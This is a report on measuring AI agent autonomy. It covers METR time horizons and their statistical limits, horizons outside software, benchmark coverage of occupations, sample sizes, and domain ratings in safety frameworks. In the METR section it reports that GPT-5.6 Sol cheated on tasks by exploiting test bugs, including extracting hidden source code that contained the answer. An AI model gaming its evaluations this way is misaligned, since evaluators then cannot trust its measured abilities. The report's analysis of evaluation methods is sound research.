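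Changing the tasks changed the ratings of the same models. GPT-5's rating rose by 55%, and the rating of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. For models released since 2023, the horizon doubled every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones. For models released since 2024, it doubled every 109 days on the old tasks and every 89 days on the new ones. The trend since 2019, a doubling about every seven months, hardly changed, though METR had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest models.

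In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. A penalty on steep slopes had made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The January values for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are therefore probably somewhat too high. Alexander Barry's METR note on the correction, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and examines how much that number depends on reasonable modelling choices.

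Opus 4.6's time horizon drops considerably, to 7 hours 11 minutes, without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. This is almost entirely because excluding them removes a few machine-learning tasks that the model does unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and Barry suspects that the drop simply shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

In another check, Barry replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. This describes a strictly better agent, yet the headline 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so if the agent sometimes fails at them, the fit has to flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve predicts more success on long tasks. The 80% horizon rose instead, almost doubling to over two hours.

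The human times are noisy too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest times in a noisy set are more likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but he can't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. Most of these choices leave the estimate inside METR's published interval, which often spans a factor of two in each direction. He thinks the selection of tasks matters more than any of these choices.

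Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original method, takes a similar view in a list of limitations he published with METR in January 2026. METR had earlier estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are a little more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, he sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

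By May 2026 the best models had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In June it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results, depending on how it scored cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

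| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Scoring cheating as failure seems right for a rating of the ability to work unaided, since a buyer wants the job done correctly. But a cheating attempt doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may well understate the model's skill. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

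In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, but tested its capabilities on only five tasks, too few to fit a reliable curve. In November, METR published a newer assessment of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The horizons above predate that assessment, so it is the better starting point for a rater who needs a current value.

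The same proportional increase in time horizon can require different gains in ability, depending on the starting point. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs for the task. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of that relationship from the data and found that it is almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly harder for AI models. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than a METR baseline on all 12 measures they used, mostly because of improved estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. If browser tasks behaved the same way, a 12-minute horizon would be a poor guide to which ones an agent can do.

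### Horizons outside software

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* examined whether other kinds of work show the same trend, using published results from nine benchmarks instead of new tests. Where scores existed for separate tasks or difficulty levels, METR fitted both the horizon and the slope. Where only an overall score existed, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score, given the estimated human times.

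| Kind of work | 50% horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | About as fast, but roughly two years behind |
| Driving (Tesla's Full Self-Driving) | Estimated by a different method | Doubling about every 20 months |
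| Answering questions about videos | No usable horizon | |
| Freelance programming, ranked by price | No usable horizon | |

These ratios describe the models of early 2025. They are also rough, because for computer use METR had only an overall score for each model and couldn't estimate the slope. Poor mouse control may explain part of the gap. The OSWorld paper, which tested agents on operating a desktop computer, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate clicks. But agents did just as badly on WebArena, a set of web tasks where they could read each page's underlying structure as text.

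The two kinds of work without a horizon are a warning against trusting every fitted curve, because a program will fit a logistic curve to almost any data. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25. With a slope that low, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. An agent with a 600-minute horizon and a slope of 0.25 would have an 80% horizon of only 13 minutes, a gap so wide that task length is a weak guide to what the agent can do.

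For video tasks, METR measured task length by the length of the video instead of the time a person would need. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put its horizon beyond 1,000 minutes. But a person can skip through a long video, and a question about it may need no more steps than a question about a short one. METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on videos in which annotators had marked the parts needed for the answer, and even the length of those parts made almost no difference to its performance.

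SWE-Lancer is harder to explain. It consists of real freelance programming jobs, each with the price the client paid, which should be a decent proxy for the hours the job takes. But the success rate of OpenAI's o1 wasn't significantly related to price, and in January 2026 Kwa wrote that he still didn't know why. In such cases, METR recommends reporting a plain percentage or the share of the money that a model earns. Evaluators could also rate tasks by complexity instead of length.

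Kwa also lists a physical task, making coffee in the real world, and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for it at about two minutes, when the model's software horizon was around two hours. Raters have little data for measuring other domains properly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that work over many steps, finds only a small set of benchmarks that report human completion times.

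### Computer use since the 2025 comparison

Agents have become much better at short computer tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a later edition of the benchmark that METR used. But the median task in the original OSWorld takes a person only about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests longer work with 108 tasks that have a median length of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim travel expenses. It reads the company's guide, collects receipts from an e-mail account and charges from a bank's website, and fills in an old-fashioned form. It also has to react when a new e-mail halfway through changes what it should claim.

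Claude Opus 4.8 did best, fully completing 20.6% of tasks with its highest reasoning setting and up to 500 steps. GPT-5.5 completed 13%. Scores with partial credit were much higher, up to 54.8%, so agents often did much of the work but got some part of it wrong. A person still has to deal with these errors, such as one wrong field in an expense claim.

METR's shortcut roughly converts overall scores to horizons by assuming a slope of 0.6 and letting the median task represent the whole set. For Claude Opus 4.8, a score of 83.5% on tasks with a median length of two minutes implies a horizon of about 13 minutes, and 20.6% on tasks with a median length of 96 minutes implies about 20 minutes. METR warns that this method can be very inaccurate when the horizon is far from a benchmark's median task length, and the first horizon is more than six times the median while the second is only about a fifth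 of it. Still, both estimates are far below the 12 hours that METR measured in software for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, so the gap between the two kinds of work was probably still wide in mid-2026.

Task length matters in these results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes. No model got above 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the models compared by length completed a longer task. But human time only partly predicted which tasks the agents failed. XLANG Lab sorted the tasks by human time into easy (under 30 minutes), medium, and hard (over two hours), and again by five models' average performance. Of the tasks hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for the agents. Of those easy for people, only 11.1% were easy for the agents and 44.4% were hard.

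One booking task has a pop-up advertisement that drifts across the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but the agent works from screenshots, and the button has moved by the time it decides where to click. Closing the advertisement takes a person little time, yet an agent can fail at it even if it has a long time horizon on software tasks.

The comparison has weaknesses. The easy group is small, since only about 33 of the 108 tasks take a person less than an hour, and fewer take under half an hour. The dividing lines for the agents are arbitrary, as XLANG Lab acknowledges, and averaging five models means the weaker ones' results can put a task in the hard group. The developers also picked tasks with known difficulties for agents, and a random sample of office work might show a closer match between human time and failure. Even so, before using a time horizon in a new domain, someone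 has to check that task length predicts failure there.

### Success bars above 80%

A 50% horizon of ten hours doesn't mean that people can hand the agent every job shorter than ten hours. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when errors are damaging and hard to spot. (Setting the required success rate according to the damage an error would do is part of deciding how much autonomy to grant.) He adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work a firm can automate. Even if people have to step in half as often, the agent's failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

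The formula gives a horizon for any required success rate, including 99%. The invented agent's 99% horizon is about 3 minutes in programming and under 4 seconds in the browser. Neither number is reliable, because both come from the far end of the curve, where models fail at easy tasks in ways the logistic shape doesn't capture.

Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 very diverse tasks in every band of task length. METR has 228 tasks in total. An agent that is right 99% of the time would fail only about three out of 300, so the 95% interval would still be about one percentage point either way. The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% were broken, so that no correct answer could pass, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

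METR expects time horizons at higher success thresholds to grow at a similar rate, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. But Kwa points out that the 80% horizon isn't a fully independent estimate, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. An agent's 80% horizon can even fall when the agent improves on tasks it completes only 20% of the time. The similar growth could therefore come partly from the shape of the curve, so it is weaker evidence than it seems.

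### Whether failure becomes more likely as a task goes on

Some researchers have looked for a mechanism behind the curve, partly hoping it would justify predictions at high required success rates. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by the time a human would need. The agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If it completed half of all ten-hour tasks, it would complete a quarter of twenty-hour tasks and an eighth of thirty-hour tasks.

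Later analyses fitted Weibull curves, a more flexible family in which success falls with task length t as exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the scale and κ the shape. The risk of failure is constant when κ = 1 and falls as the task goes on when κ is below 1. Fergus Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people, as Zhao (2026) recounts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. In February 2026 Ord withdrew his earlier hypothesis and concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

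The choice of curve makes a large difference to the horizon when the required success rate is high. All the curves below give the invented programming agent the same 50% horizon of 600 minutes.

| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk (κ = 1) | 193 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 170 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Logistic, β = 0.6 | 121 minutes | 3 minutes |
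| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 91 minutes | 31 seconds |

The 80% horizons differ by a factor of about two and the 99% horizons by a factor of about 17, so it would be valuable to know which mechanism is right. In November 2026 Zhao proved that this can't be determined from a horizon curve.

Tasks of the same length aren't equally hard. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through each hour of work on half of all tasks and a 90% chance on the other half, its risk of failure is constant within every task. Its average success rate is 70% on one-hour tasks, 53% on two-hour tasks, about 43% on three-hour tasks and 36% on four-hour tasks. From these averages alone, a reader would conclude that the risk of failing is 30% in the first hour, 24% in the second, 19% in the third and 16% in the fourth. The risk seems to fall because successes on longer tasks come increasingly from the easier kind.

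Zhao shows that this is always possible for a logistic curve with a slope of up to about 0.69 on the scale used here, which includes the invented agent's 0.6. An average over tasks with constant but different risks can reproduce such a curve exactly, and so can a set of tasks in which the risk rises over time. No amount of data from single runs can distinguish these explanations, because they all predict the same curve. Ord had already noted in 2025 that averaging could create a false decline. Zhao adds a precise statement of what the curve can't determine and a way to learn more from data that METR already collects.

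The way forward is to run each task more than once. In the example, the chance that the agent completes a one-hour task twice in a row is 25% for the harder kind and 81% for the easier kind, or 53% on average. This is exactly its success rate on a single two-hour task. With constant risk, two runs of a task are equivalent to one run of a task twice as long. If the risk rises during a task, the equivalent single task is less than twice as long, and if the risk falls, it is more than twice as long. In Zhao's notation the relation is

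m₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) · t),

where S(t) is the success rate of a single run, m₂(t) is the rate at which two runs both succeed, and k describes how risk changes within a task. A k of 1 means constant risk, a larger k rising risk and a smaller k falling risk.

Zhao applied this to METR's published runs. The data did not show a falling risk with 95% confidence for any model. In the older of METR's two data releases, comparing runs that METR had started at different times pointed to a rising risk for all five leading models. The newer release is less clear. The same comparison was possible for only five of its ten leading models and pointed to a rising risk for three of them. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but kept only the tasks that people had timed, the result disappeared for all ten.

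The negative half of this work is more convincing. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, but the main argument follows from classical results and anyone can check the example above by hand. The positive half depends on three assumptions that the data can't confirm: repeated runs are independent, the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. If the last assumption fails, the result may only mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human time. To tell these explanations apart, evaluators would have to test the same task at several lengths, for example by letting the agent do the first quarter, then the first half, then the whole task.

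Whether a manager should split a long job depends partly on why agents fail at long jobs. If errors accumulate as the agent works, checking its work at intervals and restarting from a correct state should help a good deal. If long jobs are harder throughout, splitting them may help much less.

Repeated runs also give a useful figure without any theory of risk. An agent that succeeds half the time isn't much use for jobs that recur every day. According to Zhao, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría used METR's data to calculate the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding in all four runs out of four. On average, this length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. For the invented agent, that would be about 255 minutes for programming and five minutes for browser tasks. If its runs were independent, the formula would give only about 88 minutes and under two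 minutes, respectively.

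## Rating by kind and complexity of work

A time horizon groups tasks only by length. Evaluators can instead group them by occupation, skill or number of steps, and rate each group separately.

The rating depends on how tasks are grouped. Handling matched invoices and handling disputed ones belong to the same occupation, so an evaluator who groups by occupation and tests equal numbers of each will report 66% for the accounts agent. Grouping by skill would separate its 92% on matched invoices from its 40% on disputed ones, because only the disputes involve dealing with suppliers.

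### Occupations, skills and steps

Grouping tasks by occupation or industry is convenient for buyers, who know what jobs their staff do. Results can differ a good deal between these groups. *OccuBench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated professional tasks, found that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at 77% of transportation tasks and Kimi K2.5 at 57%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in education (84%) and science (81%). *OccuBench* recommends choosing an agent by industry as well as by overall rank.

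But an occupation involves several activities, and a benchmark may test only a few of them. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) gives three models an average score of 93% for the work of an actuarial analyst. That score comes from 13 questions, which cover one of the six work activities relevant to the job. The benchmark reports this coverage next to the score, and other benchmarks should too.

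Some tasks also don't clearly belong to one occupation. For *Messier* (2026), a collection of tasks from 30 benchmarks, three language models assigned occupation codes to 4,311 tasks. At least two of the three agreed on 88.3% of them. For the other 500 or so, all three assigned different codes and a fourth model decided.

Skills, such as finding information or negotiating, occur in many jobs, so an evaluator needs fewer groups. The drawback is that most tasks need more than one skill. If an agent fails at a dispute, the evaluator may not know whether it misread the invoice or wrote a bad letter. (Grouping tasks by the cognitive abilities they demand is a related approach with its own methods.)

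Counting steps puts all work on one scale, but someone has to define a step, and a ten-step legal task falls in the same group as a ten-step programming task. Evaluators can group tasks by both kind and complexity, but with 20 kinds of work and five levels of complexity, they would have 100 groups to test.

### What agent benchmarks cover

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) uses all three groupings. It compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, with O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and the activities they involve. It divides domains into 23 job families, such as legal work, then into occupations and specific duties. It divides skills into four broad categories (information input, mental processes, interacting with others, and work output), then into 41 activities.

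GPT-5 matched the benchmark tasks to both lists. To save money, Wang and colleagues gave it a sample of 10,288 tasks. They drew tasks from the larger benchmarks in batches of five until further batches added hardly any new kinds of work. When people checked 90 of the tasks, agreement was about 90%. Some disagreements have no right answer. For example, "Build a music recommendation system" could count as media work because of its subject, or as computing because someone has to program it.

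Computing and mathematics account for by far the largest share of the benchmark tasks, but only 7.6% of US employment, according to Wang and colleagues. Other fields where most work is digital have very few tasks. They estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but across all 43 benchmarks, management accounts for 1.4% of the 19,179 matches between tasks and domains, and legal work for 0.3%, or about 58 matches.

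The exact shares are less certain. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study from DeepLearning.AI, counts 8,622 matches for computing, or 45% of the total, so computing may account for less than half. It counts 676 for management, which would be 3.5% of the total instead of 1.4%. Even the higher figure is low for a field that employs 11 million people in the US, about twice as many as computing.

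The benchmarks cover skills just as unevenly. They focus on getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when Wang and colleagues weight each job by how important the skill is to it. They include little interaction with others, though most jobs require it. Wang and colleagues suspect that convenience explains much of the imbalance, because developers prefer tasks with clear instructions and easily checked answers.

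Together, the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the domains (13 of 23 job families) and 85.4% of the skills (35 of 41 activities). These figures are less reassuring than they look, because a family apparently counts as covered even if only a handful of tasks fall into it. GDPval, the benchmark with the broadest coverage, reaches 11 families with 220 tasks.

Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of work, but often with few tasks for each occupation. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) claims to be the first to cover all 55 industries in its own classification, against 16 for GDPval, and takes every task from a real project that a practitioner completed. *JobBench* (2026) spreads the 65 tasks of its main set over 35 occupations, fewer than two each. *ORQA* (2026) tests professional knowledge with questions, so a high score doesn't show that a model can do the work. It found many models scoring above 90% for electricians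 and dentists and near zero for some other occupations. It has only one question on food preparation and serving, and advises readers to treat results for groups this small as provisional.

### Autonomy as the most complex task an agent can complete

Wang and colleagues also propose rating autonomy by task complexity, which they measure mainly by the number of distinct steps. They prefer this measure to human working time because people work at different speeds.

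The step count is based on a *trajectory*, the record of everything an agent did during a run. An automatic procedure groups low-level actions, such as clicks, into small steps with a purpose, then groups these into larger ones. In one example, some clicks form the step "adjust title fonts and sizes", others form "switch between colour themes", and both steps belong to "edit layout and theme". The complexity of a piece of work is the number of smallest steps it contains, so "edit layout and theme" would have a complexity of 2 if it contained only those two.

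Each piece, large or small, counts as a task that the agent either completed or failed. The success rate at complexity k is

SR(k) = (completed tasks of complexity k) / (all tasks of complexity k),

and the rating for a success bar H is

Autonomy = max {k : SR(k) ≥ H}.

Suppose an agent completes 95% of one-step tasks, 90% of two-step tasks, 84% of three-step tasks and 70% of four-step tasks. Its autonomy rating is 3 at a success bar of 80% and 2 at a bar of 90%, and it has no rating at a bar of 99%.

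The formula can overrate an agent. If the same agent completed 81% of five-step tasks, perhaps because the few tested happened to be easy, its rating at the 80% bar would rise to 5 even though it misses the bar at four steps. An evaluator could prevent this by requiring the agent to meet the bar at every level up to k. Wang and colleagues also include "statistical confidence" in their definition in words, but not in the formula.

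The ratings cover the trajectories that could be found for the 43 benchmarks. Agents did best in software engineering, though their success there still fell sharply as complexity rose. They showed more autonomy in design tasks. Among the four skill categories, agents did best at mental processes and work output, and struggled to find information or coordinate with others, particularly on simpler tasks. Outside computing, business and office work, most tasks had a complexity of 6 or less, so a curve that stops at 6 in those fields reflects a lack of harder test tasks and doesn't show that agents start to fail there.

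In the intended use, a user wants an agent to implement a reinforcement learning algorithm, which has complexity 14, and sets a threshold of 80%. The curve for that kind of work is below 80% at that complexity, so the system advises splitting the job into simpler parts, such as the loop that collects training data. But if nobody checks each part and errors are independent, an agent that gets each of 14 parts right 95% of the time has only a 49% chance of getting them all right.

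The curves are weak evidence about any particular agent. Those for domains and skills pool trajectories from many agents, so a field may look hard only because researchers tested older models in it. Agents could be compared fairly on only a few programming benchmarks, where Claude models did better than GPT models and the agent framework OpenHands did better than SWE-agent, mainly on tasks of medium complexity. *AI Agents for Human Work*, the study's project page, acknowledges that measuring autonomy comprehensively will take more trajectories.

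Counting steps in an agent's own run creates a further problem, because the count includes only the steps that agent took. *The Horizon Gap* instead defines the number of steps a task requires as a property of the task and its environment. If an agent gives up on a long job after two steps, the job could enter the data as a failed task of complexity 2, which might partly explain the poor results on some simple tasks. Many of the "tasks" are also fragments of a longer run, in which the agent already had the right files open and the purpose of the work in its context. A user who assigns such a fragment on its own may see a different success rate.

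Wang and colleagues checked whether higher levels are more complex by having a language model compare tasks from neighbouring levels. It judged the higher-level task more complex in 82.6% of cases, well above the 50% expected by chance, but equally or less complex in about one pair in six. The check also seems to have been small, though the number of pairs is unclear because they mention a sample of ten, which can't produce a figure of 82.6%. Their published examples also raise doubts about the ordering. Searching a README file for instructions is at level 8, while writing functions to load and prepare three datasets is at level 4.

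### How many tasks a profile needs

However an evaluator divides the work, each group needs enough tasks. If an agent succeeds at a share p of n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With 30 tasks and a success rate of 80%, the margin of error is 14 percentage points either way. The agent's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 94%, which is too wide a range for most decisions. Even if an evaluator could test one agent on all 58 legal matches, the margin would still be about 10 points.

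The formula doesn't work near 100%, so high success thresholds need a different calculation. If an agent's true success rate is 99%, its chance of completing 300 independent tasks without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Completing 300 such tasks without a failure is therefore good evidence that the agent succeeds at least about 99% of the time.

| Tasks per group | Margin at 80% success | Success rate supported if no task fails | Tasks for 20 groups |
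|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±14 points | 90% | 600 |
| 100 | ±8 points | 97% | 2,000 |
| 300 | ±4.5 points | 99% | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 99.7% | 20,000 |

A profile of 20 groups at the 99% standard therefore needs 6,000 tasks, 300 in each group. Even that is optimistic, because an agent that is right 99.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure, so the test would usually reject an agent that meets the standard. Testing many groups also makes it more likely that an agent will pass in one of them by luck. If its true rate were just under 99% in all 20 groups, it would still have about a 63% chance of completing at least one group without a failure.

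Evaluators can save effort by stopping a test once an agent fails three of its first 30 tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 99% has only about a 0.3% chance of failing three or more of them, so there is little point in running the other 270.

Running the same tasks again is cheaper than writing new ones but helps much less. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of error. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average success rate is

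(τ² + v/N) / M,

where τ² measures how much the true success rate differs from task to task, and v is the average variation between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only v/N.

Suppose an agent completes two-thirds of the tasks in a group every time and each of the others 40% of the time. Its average is 80%, and the variance between tasks (τ²) and the variance between runs of the same task (v) are both 0.08. Running each of 30 tasks once gives a margin of error of 14 points. Running each task ten times reduces it to about 11 points, while running 300 different tasks once each would reduce it to 4.5. METR's repeated runs of the same task usually all had the same outcome, so the gain from repetition may often be even smaller.

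All of this assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the work the agent will do. Milletarì and Kundu warn that deliberately selected or related tasks may need a different statistical model, and that extra runs can't correct an unrepresentative mix. Related tasks are common in benchmarks. When Wang and colleagues replayed their sampling rule on 300 tasks from TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark, it stopped after about eight tasks on average because further tasks added almost no new kinds of work. The tasks may still differ in difficulty, but all 300 probably provide less information than 300 unrelated tasks would.

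Adding tasks also can't remove errors that come from other parts of the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) distinguishes errors due to the tasks, the benchmark and the *scaffold*, or orchestration code. An evaluator who tests a model with only one scaffold won't learn how the model performs with another, however many tasks there are.

### Sharing information between task groups

Few evaluators can run 300 tasks in every group. A hierarchical model improves the estimates for small groups by assuming that the groups' true success rates come from a common distribution. It estimates the average and spread of that distribution from all the groups, then moves each group's measured rate toward the average, with larger moves for groups that have fewer tasks.

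*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes a version called the beta-binomial model. Once the model has settled on two numbers, α and β, for the common distribution, its estimate for a group with s successes in n tasks is

(s + α) / (n + α + β).

This has the same effect as adding α imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to every group. If α is 8 and β is 2, the average is 80% and counts as much as ten tasks. Suppose the accounts agent has handled ten disputed invoices and got four right. Its rating rises from 40% to 12/20, or 60%. With 80 right out of 200, the rating would be about 42%.

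If the agent's true rate on disputes is 40%, the estimate of 60% is a serious error. Moving rates toward the average usually improves estimates overall when the groups are alike, but it can make the estimate for an unusual group worse. For a jagged agent, that may be the group a manager most needs to know about. The model can move rates less if the data show that groups differ widely. With α at 1.6 and β at 0.4, the average is still 80% but weighs only as much as two tasks, and the estimate for ten disputes is 47%. But the model has to use the groups themselves to estimate how much they differ, which is difficult when there are only a few.

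An evaluator can at least check whether pooling fits the data. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work, researchers compared statistical models that treated five tasks separately with others that pooled them. They chose a pooled model because it predicted held-out results better. Similar tests with agents would show whether pooling helps on average, but could still miss a problem in a group with little data.

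Pooling can't replace missing tests either. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* notes that a hierarchical model will produce an estimate even when two sets of results share no models or scaffolds. The estimate then comes from the model's assumptions, and a reader of the profile couldn't tell. A profile should therefore report each group's number of tasks alongside its pooled estimate, and preferably its unpooled rate as well.

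*Prediction-powered inference* is another way to get more precise estimates for small groups. It combines many automatic grades with a few human ones. Suppose an automatic grader passes 85% of an agent's 1,000 reports. People check a random 100 and find that the grader's pass rate on those was 6 percentage points too high, so the corrected rate is 79%. The correction uses human grades from the same group, so it doesn't require groups to be alike. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) also shares information between groups to make the estimates more precise, and the estimates stay valid even if the groups differ.

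The savings are largest when grading is the expensive part, as with written reports. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that when a program can check the result, most of the cost comes from running the agent.

### Ratings by domain in safety frameworks

Some AI companies already rate their models separately by domain, in safety frameworks that link dangerous abilities to precautions. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models no higher than High in cybersecurity.

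Each domain has its own definitions of High and Critical, so a Critical rating in one domain doesn't mean the same level of ability or danger as in another. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

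A single level for a domain, such as "Critical", doesn't show how results vary within that domain. In a test with 22 targets, Astra broke into four of five runtimes (software that runs other programs) but only five of 14 programs that read files. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, it developed complete attacks on a widely used browser and a hardened operating system. The outside testing firm Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its set of challenges. OpenAI's and Irregular's results may differ because of the targets or because of how much help and computing power the model had.

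Small samples make these ratings less certain too. In one of the tests behind the self-improvement rating, Astra had to diagnose 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research. It scored 78%, which OpenAI says is below its threshold for High. With 41 tasks, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points.

Anthropic also evaluates its models by domain. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 assesses risks from chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. That comparison can't replace separate evaluations, because a model that is weaker on average may still be stronger at one dangerous task.

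The thresholds can also change between models. In Anthropic's policy, the CB-2 threshold covers help with new biological or chemical weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, its wording used to refer to assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support, but now refers to whether a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but comparing ratings from before and after it requires checking which wording applied.

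These levels rate potential harm, not usefulness, and the two can require scoring the same response in opposite ways. In a test of hands-on biology laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% of questions correctly, below the 80% threshold. OpenAI then counted refusals as successes, which raised the score to 90%. That is reasonable for a safety rating, because a model that refuses may well be able to answer, but a refusal would be a failure for a biologist who needed the answer.

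How much repeated attempts help also depends on the kind of work. In one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, Astra got full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts took full control of the target program. An attacker may need only one success, but a firm that relies on an agent every day needs nearly every attempt to work. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 0.2% chance of succeeding in all five.

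## Rating the abilities that tasks demand

A rating by kind of work covers only the kinds that somebody has tested. Before giving an agent a new kind of job, a manager would need dozens or hundreds of new test tasks. Rating abilities is meant to avoid that extra testing. An evaluator measures how much planning, memory or social reasoning an agent can handle, estimates how much of each a new task demands, and predicts success by comparing the two.

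*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with the high jump. An athlete who can clear at most two metres will fail at a three-metre bar. No one could predict this from the athlete's 85% success rate on past attempts without knowing how high those bars were.

Most tasks demand several abilities at once. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system with levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities. It should fail a task that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is at level 2 and the task demands level 4. Comparing the levels lets an evaluator both predict and explain the failure.

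### The demand scales of ADeLe

That preprint introduced ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a set of 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, with ratings of what each question demands on 18 scales. Each scale has a rubric that describes the levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above and gives three example questions per level. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, applied the rubrics to every question. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the preprint in *Nature* under the same title.

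Eleven of the scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The remaining two record how unusual a question is, because a model may have memorised a common one, and how much material it contains, because a model may make a mistake somewhere in a list of ten easy additions. A separate score records how hard the answer is to guess.

To rate a model on one scale, Zhou and colleagues plot its success rate at each demand level, leaving out questions whose other demands are higher than that level. The model's ability is the level at which it should succeed half the time, so a model with an ability of 4 is expected to answer only half of the included level-4 questions correctly.

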